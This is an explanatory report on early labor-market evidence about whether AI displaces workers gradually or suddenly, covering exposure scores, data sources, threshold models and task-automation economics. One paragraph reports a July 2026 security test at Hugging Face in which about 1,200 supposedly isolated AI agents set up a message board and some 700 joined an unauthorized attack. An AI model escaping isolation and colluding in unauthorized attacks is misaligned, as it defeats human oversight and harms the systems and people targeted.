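# Early Labor-Market Evidence on Whether AI Displaces Workers Suddenly or Gradually

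## How economists measure AI's effect on jobs

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code and images on request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists have argued since then about how it affects employment. It might gradually reduce demand for certain workers, as each new version takes on a few more tasks. Or employment might hardly change for years and then drop sharply, once the technology becomes good enough or cheap enough for employers to reorganize work around it. A government can adjust to a slow decline as it happens, but may have little time to respond to a sudden one.

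Either effect is hard to measure. Employers rarely record why they left a post empty. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, reviews the US government's statistics and concludes that no single source, federal or otherwise, can show how firms' adoption of AI changes employment. Economists therefore estimate these effects indirectly, by scoring each occupation on how much of its work AI could do and then comparing hiring, employment and pay in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations.

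### Tasks and exposure scores

Exposure scores are based on the idea that an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Most researchers take these bundles from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Each task is a short statement of something people in one occupation do. For example, online merchants e-mail customers to confirm their orders, and casino cashiers cash checks for patrons. The best-known exposure score, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), uses a version of O\*NET that lists 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks.

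Their test is about time. Human raters and, separately, the AI model GPT-4 judged whether access to a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) would let a worker finish a task in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. If the model alone would do that, the task counts in full. If the saving would require additional software around the model, the task counts half. All other tasks count zero. So

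exposure score = (directly exposed tasks + ½ × tasks that need added software) ÷ all tasks.

Suppose a leasing agent's job has ten tasks. A language model directly speeds up two of them, writing listings and answering routine e-mails. Four more (scheduling viewings, checking references, preparing contracts and updating accounts) would go twice as fast only if someone connected the model to the agency's calendar and files. The other four, such as showing apartments and inspecting them for damage, take as long as before. The software-dependent tasks count half, so the score is (2 + ½ × 4) ÷ 10 = 0.4. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower bound that leaves those tasks out, which would be 0.2 here, and an upper bound that counts them in full, which would be 0.6.

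They also give tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. Say the agent has five of each, and the supplemental ones are the two writing tasks, two of the software-dependent tasks and one of the last four. The weights then total 15, and the score drops to (2 + ½ × 6) ÷ 15, or about 0.33.

The human raters' average across all occupations was 0.30. On that measure, about 19% of US workers worked in occupations where more than half the tasks were exposed. The ratings are rough. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on about two thirds of them, and the human raters knew AI well but mostly did not know the occupations. The task list is also uneven. Beech notes that O\*NET's compilers update each occupation infrequently, using an average of 71 observations, and that some of the data go back to 2006.

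These scores date from 2023, which is a larger problem for judging whether displacement is sudden or gradual. Economists still use them to rank occupations in 2026, although AI models have improved greatly. A fixed score can separate more exposed occupations from less exposed ones, but it cannot show when AI became good enough to take over a task, which is the moment that matters for a theory of sudden displacement.

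Exposure scores do not forecast job loss. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left open whether a faster task helps the worker or replaces her, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the job will vanish. Alex Imas's newsletter essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* contrasts a management consultant, whose job scores high but contains many tasks that still need a person, with a truck driver, whose job scores lower but consists mostly of driving. Automating driving could end the driver's job. The effect on jobs also depends on customer demand. If each worker makes ten times as many calculators and buyers want no more than before, a firm of ten needs only one worker. If the lower price brings in enough new buyers, the firm hires more workers.

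### Scores from observed use

Researchers can also score occupations by what people already do with AI. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses software to sort samples of Claude conversations by the O\*NET task they resemble. The index's June report (Anthropic, 2026) defines "observed exposure" as the share of an occupation's tasks that people visibly do with Claude. It treats scores like Eloundou's as "theoretical exposure", an upper bound on what is possible.

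Observed use is closer to what happens at work, but it depends on who uses Claude. Computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of the usage and 4% of US employment. The mix of users also changes. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total on Claude's chat service, according to Anthropic's March 2026 report, partly because casual users were signing up. An occupation's share of conversations can therefore change even if nobody in it works differently.

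Unlike the 2023 scores, the index separates use that does the task from use that assists the worker, which Anthropic calls automation and augmentation. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in an *Anthropic Economic Index report*, define both by patterns of conversation. Automation is either directive, where the user hands over a task such as translating a document and takes the result, or a feedback loop, where the user mostly reports what went wrong, for instance by pasting in error messages, until the task is done. Augmentation includes learning, where the user asks for explanations, working together on successive drafts, and asking for comments on work the user has already done. In the first release, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, classed 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation.

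A table in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) includes the teacher's task of preparing, administering and grading tests. Of the conversations matched to this task, 58% were directive and 4% were feedback loops, so 62% were automating, against 36% assisting. The task gets the label "automation" because the automating share is larger. The label doesn't show how far apart the shares are. Two other tasks in the table both count as augmentation, one at 48.2% to 47.9% and the other at 72% to 27%.

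The balance also shifts from one release to the next. Automating use had overtaken assisting use by the September 2025 report, but Anthropic found that by November 2025 assisting use was ahead again on the chat service, by 52% to 45%. The results of any study that sorts occupations by this split therefore depend somewhat on which release it uses. The labels also describe conversations rather than staffing decisions, and a person who hands a dull task to Claude may spend the time saved on a better one.

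### Hires and separations

Employment can fall even if dismissals don't rise. A firm's headcount at the end of a year equals its headcount at the start, plus hires, minus separations (workers who quit or are dismissed). If a firm of 100 loses 30 people a year and hires 20 instead of its usual 30, it ends the year with 90.

If the firm keeps losing 30% of its staff each year and hiring 20 people, headcount falls to 83, then 78, and eventually settles near 67, because 30% of 67 is about 20. A gradual decline in headcount over several years can therefore result from a single abrupt cut in hiring. The hiring rate also misleads, because once the firm has shrunk to 67, its 20 hires again equal 30% of staff, the same rate as before the cut. Tucker (2026) found this effect in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper. The hiring rate for workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries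 had largely recovered by early 2025 because the number of young people working there had shrunk.

Statistics on job loss mostly miss a decline in hiring. Weekly unemployment insurance claims cover only people who file, and people without recent employment, such as graduates whom no firm has hired, usually do not qualify. The notices that US law requires before mass layoffs cover only larger employers and do not count people who were never hired.

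### Where the numbers come from

Research on AI and jobs draws mainly on four kinds of data. Beech and Goldschlag (2026) describe the strengths and gaps of each in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. No source is timely, large and detailed all at once.

| Source | Speed | Size | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll records, such as those of the payroll company ADP | Monthly | Millions of workers | Age, job title and base pay, but only for the company's clients |
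| Household survey (the Current Population Survey) | Monthly | More than 65,000 households | Age, occupation and unemployment, but too few people for fine groups |
| Tax-based government records (the Quarterly Workforce Indicators) | Quarterly, about three quarters late | Millions of wage records | Age, industry, state, earnings, hires and separations, but no occupation |
| Online job postings | Daily | Very large, but only jobs that employers advertise online | Occupation, skills and sometimes offered pay, but not whether anyone got the job |

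The household survey produces the official unemployment rate, and its sample represents the whole country but is too small to study narrow groups. Goldschlag considers it unsuitable for programmers aged 22 to 25, for example, the kind of group where an early effect of AI might appear.

Tax-based records solve the problem of small samples. Employers report each worker's wages to the state every quarter for unemployment insurance, and the Census Bureau links these reports into histories of where each person worked. The records don't list occupations, so researchers have to assign exposure scores to whole industries, which gives a hospital's nurses and programmers the same score. Goldschlag's main proposal for these records is to add occupation codes, which Washington State already requires employers to report.

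*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of young workers by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses payroll records from ADP because they include job titles and are available quickly. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, but it over-represents large firms and AI-exposed occupations compared with the economy as a whole. About 30% of the sample lacks a job title, which the researchers fill in from the same worker's other records where they can.

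Job postings are the fastest source of data but the least direct measure of employment. In one 2024 analysis that Beech cites, 18% to 22% of online listings were "ghost jobs", which companies advertise but don't intend to fill. The government counts actual hires and separations in a monthly survey of about 16,000 establishments, but only by industry.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations

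Ideally, economists would compare workers at firms that adopted AI with similar workers at firms that did not, but US data rarely make this possible. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, but it does not link the answers to its own records of those firms' workers. Estimates of the share of businesses using AI also vary widely, from 9% to 78% for 2025 in Goldschlag's compilation, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted as AI.

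Most studies compare occupations that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed, because interest rates, recessions and the aftermath of the pandemic affect employment everywhere. A fall in the number of programmers proves little if every other occupation is shrinking too. Economists use the less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened to the exposed ones without AI. If exposed employment goes from 100 to 97 while less exposed employment goes from 100 to 108, the exposed group has a shortfall of about 10%, because 97 is about 10% below 108. The choice of exposure score affects which occupations fall in each group. Equitable Growth, the research center that published Beech's brief, reports positive, negative and neutral findings among studies that use exposure scores, and attributes the variety partly to differences in how the scores are calculated.

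Comparing employment in exposed occupations with the rest works only if the two groups would have moved together without AI. Often they were already diverging, which economists call a pre-trend. Suppose employment in exposed occupations had been growing two percentage points a year more slowly than the rest since 2019. If that trend continued, it alone would widen the gap by six points in the three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An economist who measured a ten-point widening over those years and attributed it all to AI would then overstate the effect. Subtracting the six points is correct only if the trend would have continued without AI, which nobody can observe. If exposed occupations had instead been growing faster than the rest, equal growth after the release could hide a negative effect of AI.

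Pre-trends make it harder to estimate the size of AI's effect and to date any sudden change. Two studies in Goldschlag's review, one of job postings and one of career profiles, find that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release.

Even a clean comparison measures a relative gap, not the number of jobs lost. For example, two occupations might each have 100 workers and be on track to grow to 104 without AI. If AI leads employers in the exposed occupation to hire four fewer people, and those four find work in the other occupation, the first ends up with 100 workers and the second with 108. The exposed occupation is then about 7%, or eight jobs, below the comparison group, although it is missing only four jobs and total employment is 208 with or without AI.

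Published indices can have the same defect. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, examine an OECD index that measures how fast hiring of people with AI skills grows relative to all hiring. The index rises when AI hiring speeds up and also when other hiring slows down, and readers cannot tell which happened without the underlying counts. They recommend that publishers release the counts, but show that even this would not prove causation, because a common shock can move AI hiring and employment together.

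Where employment counts are available, relative and absolute changes can give different impressions. In the ADP sample, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers, while total employment in that age group had fallen by 1.9% since November 2022.

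## What would count as a threshold effect

The 19% shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations is for a single date, June 2026. The gap could have opened in one quarter or widened a little every month since 2022. To tell which happened, an economist has to decide beforehand what would count as a sudden change.

A threshold effect occurs when a small change in AI's ability, cost or use causes a large change in employment or pay. Researchers need to define "small" and "large" with numbers beforehand, because otherwise they could call almost any decline sudden after the fact. For example, one economist might require employment in an occupation to fall by at least 10% while the cost of AI changes by less than 5%, and a stricter one might require a 20% fall.

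### Jumps, kinks, S-curves and tipping points

Let E stand for employment and x for whatever drives it, such as AI's ability or simply the date. In a jump, the level of employment changes at once when x reaches some value c:

E = a − b·x before c, and E = a − b·x − J from c onward.

On a graph, the line breaks off at c and resumes J jobs lower, with the same slope as before. In a kink, the line bends without breaking:

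E = a − b·x before c, and E = a − b·x − k·(x − c) from c onward.

With a kink, employment growth slows at the threshold c, but no jobs are lost at that point. If an occupation has been growing by 2% a year and then stops growing, three years later it is about 6% smaller than it would have been. Because the loss depends on how long the slower growth lasts, a kink is weaker evidence of a threshold effect than a jump.

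One decision by an employer can cause both a jump and a kink. When the firm of 100 in the earlier example cut its yearly hiring from 30 people to 20, its hires dropped suddenly, which is a jump, but its headcount had only a kink, a change in trend.

An S-curve has neither a break nor a bend at any one point. It starts slowly, speeds up and levels off:

E = E₀ − K ÷ (1 + e^(−a − b·x)),

where E₀ is employment before AI, K is the ceiling (the number of jobs eventually lost) and b is the speed. The middle of the curve, from 10% to 90% of the eventual loss, takes 4.4 ÷ b. If x counts years and b is 1, that is 4.4 years. If b is 20 it is about eleven weeks, and in quarterly data nobody could distinguish the curve from a jump.

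A tipping point is harder to define because scholars use the term in many ways. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, counted 23 features in published definitions and found no clear division by discipline. Van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016), in *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?*, want to reserve the term for any case in which change feeds on itself and drives a system to a new state. One of their examples is the Veluwemeer, a shallow Dutch lake. Nutrients gradually clouded its water until the plants on the bottom began to die for lack of light. Losing the plants made the water cloudier, and in the late 1960s the lake turned murky and was very hard to restore.

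Employment records seldom reveal feedback of this kind, but they do show whether jobs come back. For labor markets the practical definition is therefore a threshold whose effect does not reverse when its cause is undone. Suppose a firm of 100 hands some work to AI once AI costs less than 80% of what the workers cost, and lays off 30 people. It pays for new software and retrains its managers. Going back would mean recruiting and training again, so the firm rehires only if AI comes to cost more than 130% of what workers would. Writing p for the cost of AI relative to workers,

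E = 100 until p falls below 0.8, and then E = 70 until p rises above 1.3.

If the cost p falls from 1.0 to 0.75 and then returns to 1.0, the firm still has 70 workers. If the 0.8 threshold applied in both directions, as in a simple jump, the firm would have 100 again. A graph of the firm's employment against p has two horizontal lines, at 70 and 100 workers, and for any p between 0.8 and 1.3 the firm may be on either, depending on its past.

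There is some reason to expect this pattern. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, points out that firms rarely abandon a new technology for an old one, because they cannot recover the cost of adopting it. The exceptions are mostly business practices that take staff time rather than money to adopt. By that reasoning, a firm could easily drop a chatbot subscription, but not an AI system it had rebuilt a department around. AI's ability is unlikely to decline, however, so economists may seldom see the cause reversed. They would have to rely on a price increase, a legal ban or the end of a slump.

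### Divergence between groups

A widening gap between young and experienced workers is a different thing from all four shapes. It compares people with other people, whereas a jump or a kink compares one moment with another. If O is the employment of older workers and Y that of young workers, both set to 100 at the start, the divergence at time t is

D(t) = O(t) − Y(t).

Suppose young workers' employment falls by three points a year while older workers' rises by two. The gap between them, D, then grows steadily by five points a year and reaches 20 after four years. The same gap could also open in one month. A researcher who finds a gap of 20 therefore knows which group is losing ground, but has to plot D month by month to learn whether the change was sudden.

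### Sudden in relation to what

A change can be sudden with respect to one variable and gradual with respect to another, so a claim of suddenness needs to name the driving variable. In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, Lamberson and Page distinguish a "direct" tip, in which gradual change in a variable leads to a jump in that same variable, from a "contextual" tip, in which it leads to a jump in another. A drop in employment set off by AI's ability would be contextual, while job losses that caused further job losses would be direct.

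*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an example from a simulated economy. As AI's skill at coordinating work rises from 0.80 to 1.04 on the model's scale, the employment of twelve human specialists drops to zero near 0.85. The model doesn't specify how fast that skill improves, so AI might take a week or ten years to get from 0.84 to 0.86.

Even if AI's abilities improve quickly, employers may adjust slowly. Suppose AI passes a firm's threshold and the firm no longer needs any of its 100 clerks. If it stops hiring but lays no one off, and 30% of the remaining clerks leave each year, it still employs 34 of them three years later. Its number of clerks declines smoothly even though its need for them ended suddenly.

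Employment can also fall suddenly without a threshold effect. Suppose an occupation loses one job for each point AI gains on some test. If the best score doesn't improve for two years and the next model scores 20 points higher, 20 jobs may disappear within months, even though employment responds linearly to AI ability.

### Sudden in every firm, gradual in total

Individual employers have good reason to switch abruptly from workers to AI. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that gives each task to whichever person or AI agent costs least, counting the risk of errors as a cost. Once AI becomes even slightly cheaper than the worker doing a task, the firm gives AI the whole task, unless some rule requires it to keep people involved.

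What happens to total employment depends on whether firms reach that point together. Suppose AI's ability rises one unit a year, each firm replaces some of its workers once ability passes the firm's own threshold, and the thresholds follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The share of firms that have switched by the time ability reaches x is then

share = Φ((x − m) ÷ s),

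where Φ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. In the busiest twelve months ability goes from half a unit below the mean to half a unit above it, and the share of firms that switch is Φ(0.5 ÷ s) − Φ(−0.5 ÷ s).

If the spread of firms' thresholds, s, is 2, about 20% of firms switch in the busiest year, 17% in each of the years just before and after it, and 12% in each of the years next to those. The total share that has switched therefore rises slowly along an S-curve. If s is 0.25, about 95% of firms switch in the busiest year. If each firm replaces 30% of its workers when it switches, total employment falls that year by 6% when s is 2 and by 29% when s is 0.25. Firms switch equally abruptly in both cases, and only the spread of their thresholds differs.

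Published statistics can blur even the second case. If the midpoint of the change falls on New Year's Day, annual figures show about half of the change in each of two years.

This pattern predates AI. Hall shows that if a technology's benefits vary among users along a bell-shaped curve and its cost holds steady or falls, adoption follows the usual S-curve, starting slowly, accelerating and then leveling off. Electric motors supplied about 4% of the horsepower in US manufacturing in 1898 and about 90% by around 1940, and the share rose smoothly in between. But installing electric power meant redesigning a factory's whole layout and reassigning its tasks, which was not a smooth change for the people who worked there.

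Hamermesh (1988), in *Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs*, found the same contrast in employment itself, using monthly records from seven manufacturing plants of one large US company over a little more than four years in the 1980s. In each plant, the number of production workers stayed almost constant as output rose and fell, then moved sharply around the largest changes in output. By his estimate, managers typically adjusted a plant's workforce only when the number of workers they wanted was about 80% above or 45% below the number they had. Total employment across the seven plants fluctuated continuously, which hid these jumps and made adjustment look gradual. He warned that this company might not be typical, but adding plants together can hide jumps whether or not it is.

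A smooth national employment series does not rule out abrupt replacement inside firms. National employment would fall abruptly only if many firms crossed the threshold at about the same time. They might do so because they rent the same AI models or because competition forces them to, as some models of sudden displacement assume.

### A slow start fits a low ceiling and a high one

If displacement follows an S-curve, early data are of little use for estimating its ceiling, K. While losses are still small compared with K, the formula reduces to roughly K·e^a·e^(b·x). The data can then determine the product K·e^a but not K itself, so a small K with a large a fits about as well as a large K with a small a.

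In a hypothetical example, AI eventually removes 10% of jobs in one occupation and 60% in another. The percentage removed after t years is 10 ÷ (1 + 19·e^(−0.8t)) in the first and 60 ÷ (1 + 119·e^(−0.7t)) in the second.

| Year | Jobs lost, ceiling of 10% | Jobs lost, ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 7.3% |
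| 6 | 8.6% | 21.5% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 54.1% |

For three years the two curves differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point, well within survey error. They separate once the lower curve passes its midpoint and begins to slow. In year 3, a loss of just under 4% could be the beginning of either a modest adjustment or the near collapse of an occupation.

The history of technology adoption offers only partial help. *Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021) describes the economist Zvi Griliches's study of hybrid corn, which fitted an S-curve to adoption by American farmers in each of 132 districts. The ceilings differed by region, and Griliches set them by hand. Districts with lower ceilings also adopted more slowly, so in that case the early pace gave some indication of the final level. But Griliches could see this because his records ran to 1956, two decades after hybrid seed had taken hold in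 Iowa. Across twelve industrial innovations that Stokey also reviews, the time until half of the large firms had adopted ranged from 0.9 to 15 years.

The shape of the adoption curve may help identify its cause. Young (2007), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, argues that contagion, social pressure and learning from others' results each restrict how the curve can accelerate. That is a reason to collect frequent data on AI use early on, though it does not establish the ceiling on adoption.

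### Three hard cases

Mass layoffs in a recession are sudden, as they were in the US in 1974–75 and 1982. Hamermesh attributes this to the fixed cost of changing a workforce, which leads firms to ignore small shocks and overreact to large ones. Demand drove these layoffs, so they had nothing to do with AI. Most cuts in the plants Hamermesh studied were also temporary, and the company soon restored employment to its earlier level.

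A recession that arrives when AI is cheap and capable is harder to classify. Firms that would never have reorganized in good times may do so after a layoff, and then not rehire. Van Nes and colleagues allow for this, since a system can tip either because outside conditions slowly wear down its stability or because a single shock, such as a forest fire, pushes it over. Only slow erosion gives statistical warning in advance. If exposed occupations stayed smaller after sales recovered, and less exposed ones in the same industries did not, it would be fair to call the change a tipping point. The recession and AI would both be necessary causes, so it would be wrong to attribute the change to either one alone.

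When a company releases a much better model overnight, AI ability jumps, and employment may or may not follow. In the earlier example with a wide spread of thresholds (s = 2), a release that raises ability by four units at the center of the distribution carries 68% of firms past their thresholds at once. This would be sudden, but it would not be a threshold effect because a large change in ability caused it. A threshold effect occurs when a minor update carries many firms past the point where AI is worth using.

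Whether progress looks sudden also depends on how ability is measured. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) plots AI's success rate on tasks against the time the tasks take a person. If the curve is steep, a better model shifts it to the right, and AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length. If the curve is nearly flat, a better model raises the success rate a little at every task length. Some reported leaps in ability may come partly from pass-or-fail scoring, since a model that improves steadily can go from failing to passing within one release. Test scores also have no natural unit, so rescaling them can make a jump look gradual. Cost in dollars and the share of tasks that firms hand to AI are therefore better measures.

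A group divergence, in which employment falls among young workers and rises among older ones, could occur under any of the shapes above. Total employment may not change at all. In an occupation with 20 young and 80 older workers, for example, a 10% fall in the young group and a 2.5% rise in the older group would each amount to two people. The divergence could come from a threshold, if AI has become good enough for entry-level tasks but not good enough to replace older workers' judgment. It could equally come from a slow drift that began before ChatGPT. To count as a threshold effect, the young group's own employment or hiring would have to change abruptly at some level of AI ability, cost or use, and by more than its earlier ups and downs.

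### What each would look like in the data

The table describes a whole occupation rather than one employer, on the assumption that AI is the cause. Task use is the share of the occupation's tasks that people hand over to AI. A jump and a tipping point look much alike until the cause weakens, so the recovery row is the most useful for telling them apart.

| | Gradual displacement | Jump | Tipping point |
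|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Falls a little each quarter as AI use spreads | Drops within a quarter or two, then holds at a lower level | Drops, and may keep falling as each cut prompts others |
| Separations | Close to normal, since most of the decline comes from not replacing people who quit | Layoffs spike, unless firms shrink through hiring alone | Layoffs spike, and some firms that kept their workers close |
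| Pay | Slips slowly behind pay in less exposed occupations | Offers to new hires fall within months, and existing staff see smaller changes | Offers fall and stay low even when demand for the product returns |
| Task use | Rises steadily | Shifts quickly from assisting workers to doing the task once AI passes some cost or ability | Shifts quickly, and firms do not take tasks back when AI becomes dearer |
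| Differences between firms | Either every firm trims a little, or firms cut sharply at scattered dates | Most firms cut within the same few months | Most firms cut together, and the rest copy them or lose customers |
| Recovery | Jobs return slowly if the cause fades | Jobs return once the cause falls back past the same threshold | Jobs stay away unless the cause falls far below the original threshold |

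## Why gradual progress in AI could cut jobs suddenly

If AI improves gradually, employment will also fall gradually, unless something turns a small improvement into a large change in staffing. This could happen in four ways. All-AI firms could become cheap enough to undercut firms staffed by people. AI could learn the last task that kept a person in a job. A recession could push many firms into reorganizations they had been delaying. Or an employer could switch its whole operation to a new system on a single day. Only some of these would produce warning signs in the statistics, and the signs would differ.

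### All-AI firms undercut human firms

Imas and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, model an economy in which people and AI agents sort themselves into competing firms. A firm's output depends on how good its members are at their tasks, which the model calls competence, and on how well they work together, which it calls coordination. More competence raises output per member at every size. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before handoffs and meetings eat up the gains from dividing the work. In the paper's numerical example,

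best size of firm = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1.

Human specialists have a coordination score of 0.75, so the best size for their firm is six members. The best size rises to between 16 and 17 at a score of 0.90 and to 57 at 0.97, and at 1 it has no limit. Steady progress in coordination therefore increases the best size by larger and larger amounts. A firm of AI agents with a score above 1 can keep lowering its costs by adding more agents.

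Whether people lose their jobs gradually or suddenly depends on how well they work in the same firm as AI. Let a(λ) be the highest output per member that a firm can reach when a share λ of its members are people, so a(0) is the figure for an all-AI firm and a(1) the figure for an all-human one. If mixed firms do better than the average of the two, a(λ) is concave. Firms then employ both people and AI, and they reduce the human share little by little as AI improves. If mixed firms do worse than that average, a(λ) is convex and every firm is either all human or all AI, so gradual progress in AI can cut jobs suddenly.

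Proposition 5 of the paper covers both cases. Write r for the cost of running one AI agent and w₀ for workers' outside option, meaning what they could get without these jobs. In the sagging case, provided that some all-AI firms are already in business, everyone has a job as long as

a(0) ÷ r < a(1) ÷ w₀,

and nobody does once the inequality reverses. Until then,

pay = the larger of w₀ and r × a(1) ÷ a(0).

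Suppose an AI agent costs 1, workers' outside option is worth 0.5 and a human firm produces 10 units per worker. When all-AI firms also produce 10 units per agent, each unit costs them 0.1. Human firms have to match that price, so they can pay at most 1 per worker. As AI firms become more productive, the price and workers' pay both fall.

| Output per AI agent | Cost per unit in AI firms | Most that human firms can pay | Human jobs |
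|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 1.00 | All |
| 12.5 | 0.080 | 0.80 | All |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.63 | All |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.50 | All, but workers are indifferent |
| 21 | 0.048 | 0.48 | None |

In a hypothetical case, AI productivity doubles without eliminating any jobs, and a further 5% increase then eliminates all of them. An economist who looked only at employment would see no effect until the end, but workers would already have lost half their pay. They would lose almost nothing more when the jobs disappeared, because by then the jobs would pay no more than their best alternative.

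That last result depends on pay falling freely. The jump would come sooner and hurt workers more if contracts, a minimum wage or fear of damaging morale stopped employers from paying less than 0.8. Human firms would then fail when AI output reached 12.5 instead of 20, and their workers would drop from 0.8 to 0.5 at once.

For the arching case, suppose instead that people and AI complement each other, so that

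a(λ) = (1 − λ) × A + 10λ + 8λ(1 − λ),

where A is output per agent in an all-AI firm and the last term is the gain from mixing. Once pay has fallen to 0.5, the best firms are 59% human when A is 20, the point at which every job vanished in the table. They are 42% human at 24, 27% at 28 and 13% at 32, and the last person leaves at 36.

A continuous decline can still be fast. In one of the paper's simulations of mixed firms, the employment of specialists falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero while AI's task skills rise only from 3 to about 3.3. Some economists would call this a threshold effect, even though the decline is continuous, because a 10% improvement removes every specialist. The curve can also change from arching to sagging as AI gets better at coordinating. Employment would then decline slowly before it dropped, so a slow early decline would not rule out a sudden drop later.

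Imas and colleagues describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts, and their model makes strong assumptions. Firms can rent any number of identical AI agents at a constant cost, while the supply of people is fixed. Starting a firm, closing one and retraining staff all cost nothing, and prices and pay adjust fully at every level of AI ability. Proposition 5 also allows only one type of worker. With many types, each could reach its threshold at a different level of AI ability, splitting the single drop into smaller ones, much as happens when firms' thresholds are widely spread.

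AI agents also still coordinate poorly in teams. In the studies that Imas and colleagues collect, systems of several agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Ord estimates that a team's output is roughly its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce only three to five times as much. Imas and colleagues note that this estimate probably understates the value of teams, because it ignores how much sooner they finish.

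They also count the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a failure of coordination. During a security test, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated set up a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack that nobody had authorized. But the episode also suggests that part of the obstacle is directing agents, since hundreds of them acted together without doing their assigned work.

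If this mechanism is at work, pay in exposed occupations should fall before employment does, but only where all-AI firms already operate and set the price. In the paper's simulation of separate firms, workers lose their pay premium and their jobs at the same time. Online freelancers, who are effectively one-person firms, come closest to the model's conditions, and their pay and job volume have already fallen.

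The mix of businesses might also change early. Imas and colleagues cite evidence that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other startups of the same age. They recommend tracking how much firms spend on AI relative to payroll, and testing how output grows with the number of identical AI agents. Ordinary benchmarks test one agent at a time, so they could miss the small improvement in coordination between agents that makes all-AI firms competitive.

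### The last human task in a job

Jobs can disappear even if the firm survives. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, the quality of each step multiplies the value of all the others, so one bad step can ruin the product. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to the tasks within a job. If AI takes over some of the tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better, which raises the value of the job's whole output.

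Imas's newsletter essay on automation gives the example of a worker who has eight hours to do four tasks. The quality of each task is the hours she spends on it divided by two, and output is the product of the four qualities. If she spends two hours on each task, every task has quality 1 and output is 1. If AI does one task at quality 1, she can spend 2.67 hours on each of the others, which raises their quality to 1.33 and output to 2.37. If AI does two tasks at quality 1, output is 4.

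AI does not even have to match her. Automating k of a job's n tasks raises output if AI's quality exceeds

her original quality × ((n − k) ÷ n)^((n − k) ÷ k).

For the first of four tasks this is 0.75³, so AI that is 42% as good as she was would be enough.

The same arithmetic can produce sudden changes once the firm has to pay for AI. Suppose the firm wants one such job done and renting AI costs 2 units of output per task. The last column of the table shows the highest wage the firm would pay the worker rather than leave the job undone or give AI all four tasks.

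| AI quality | Tasks AI does | Output | Most the firm would pay the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 32 | 18 |
| 3.0 | 3 | 108 | 29 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 172 | 23 |
| 3.9 | 3 | 237 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 3 | 256 | 2 |
| 4.1 | 4 | 283 | 0 |

In the table, AI's quality rises smoothly, but two things change abruptly. The firm goes from no automated tasks to two when AI's quality reaches about 1.12, because automating only one task is not yet profitable. Gans and Goldfarb call this bundled adoption. The worker's value then rises for a long time and collapses within the last third of AI's improvement. By spending all day on one task, she has raised her quality from 1 to 4, so the firm needs her until AI is four times as good as she originally was.

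Her actual pay would depend on how many other people could do the job and how well she could bargain. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, adds that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because her work may be worth more but the firm also has a better alternative to her.

A high upfront cost of automation can make job losses more abrupt. In a hypothetical from Imas's essay, automating any one task costs $10 million. Suppose a firm employs 100 people at $80,000 each in a job made up of 20 equal tasks. Automating the first task saves 5% of their time, worth $400,000 a year, and takes 25 years to pay off. Automating the last remaining task saves the whole $8 million annual wage bill and pays off in 15 months. A commenter under the essay concluded that firms might not invest until technology developed elsewhere had automated the other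 19 tasks, and then eliminate the job almost overnight.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models how jumps can also come from the order of the steps in a job. A worker who uses AI for a single step has to check the result, but if AI does several neighboring steps in a row, she checks only the last one. Suppose a report takes five steps, each an hour by hand. AI gets each step right with probability p, a check takes 20 minutes, and after a failed check AI redoes everything since the previous one. The worker saves the most time on average by checking every step if p is between a third and a half, three times if it is between 0.5 and 0.62, twice up to about 0.75, and only once above that. As p rises gradually, the number of steps that AI does unchecked therefore rises in jumps.

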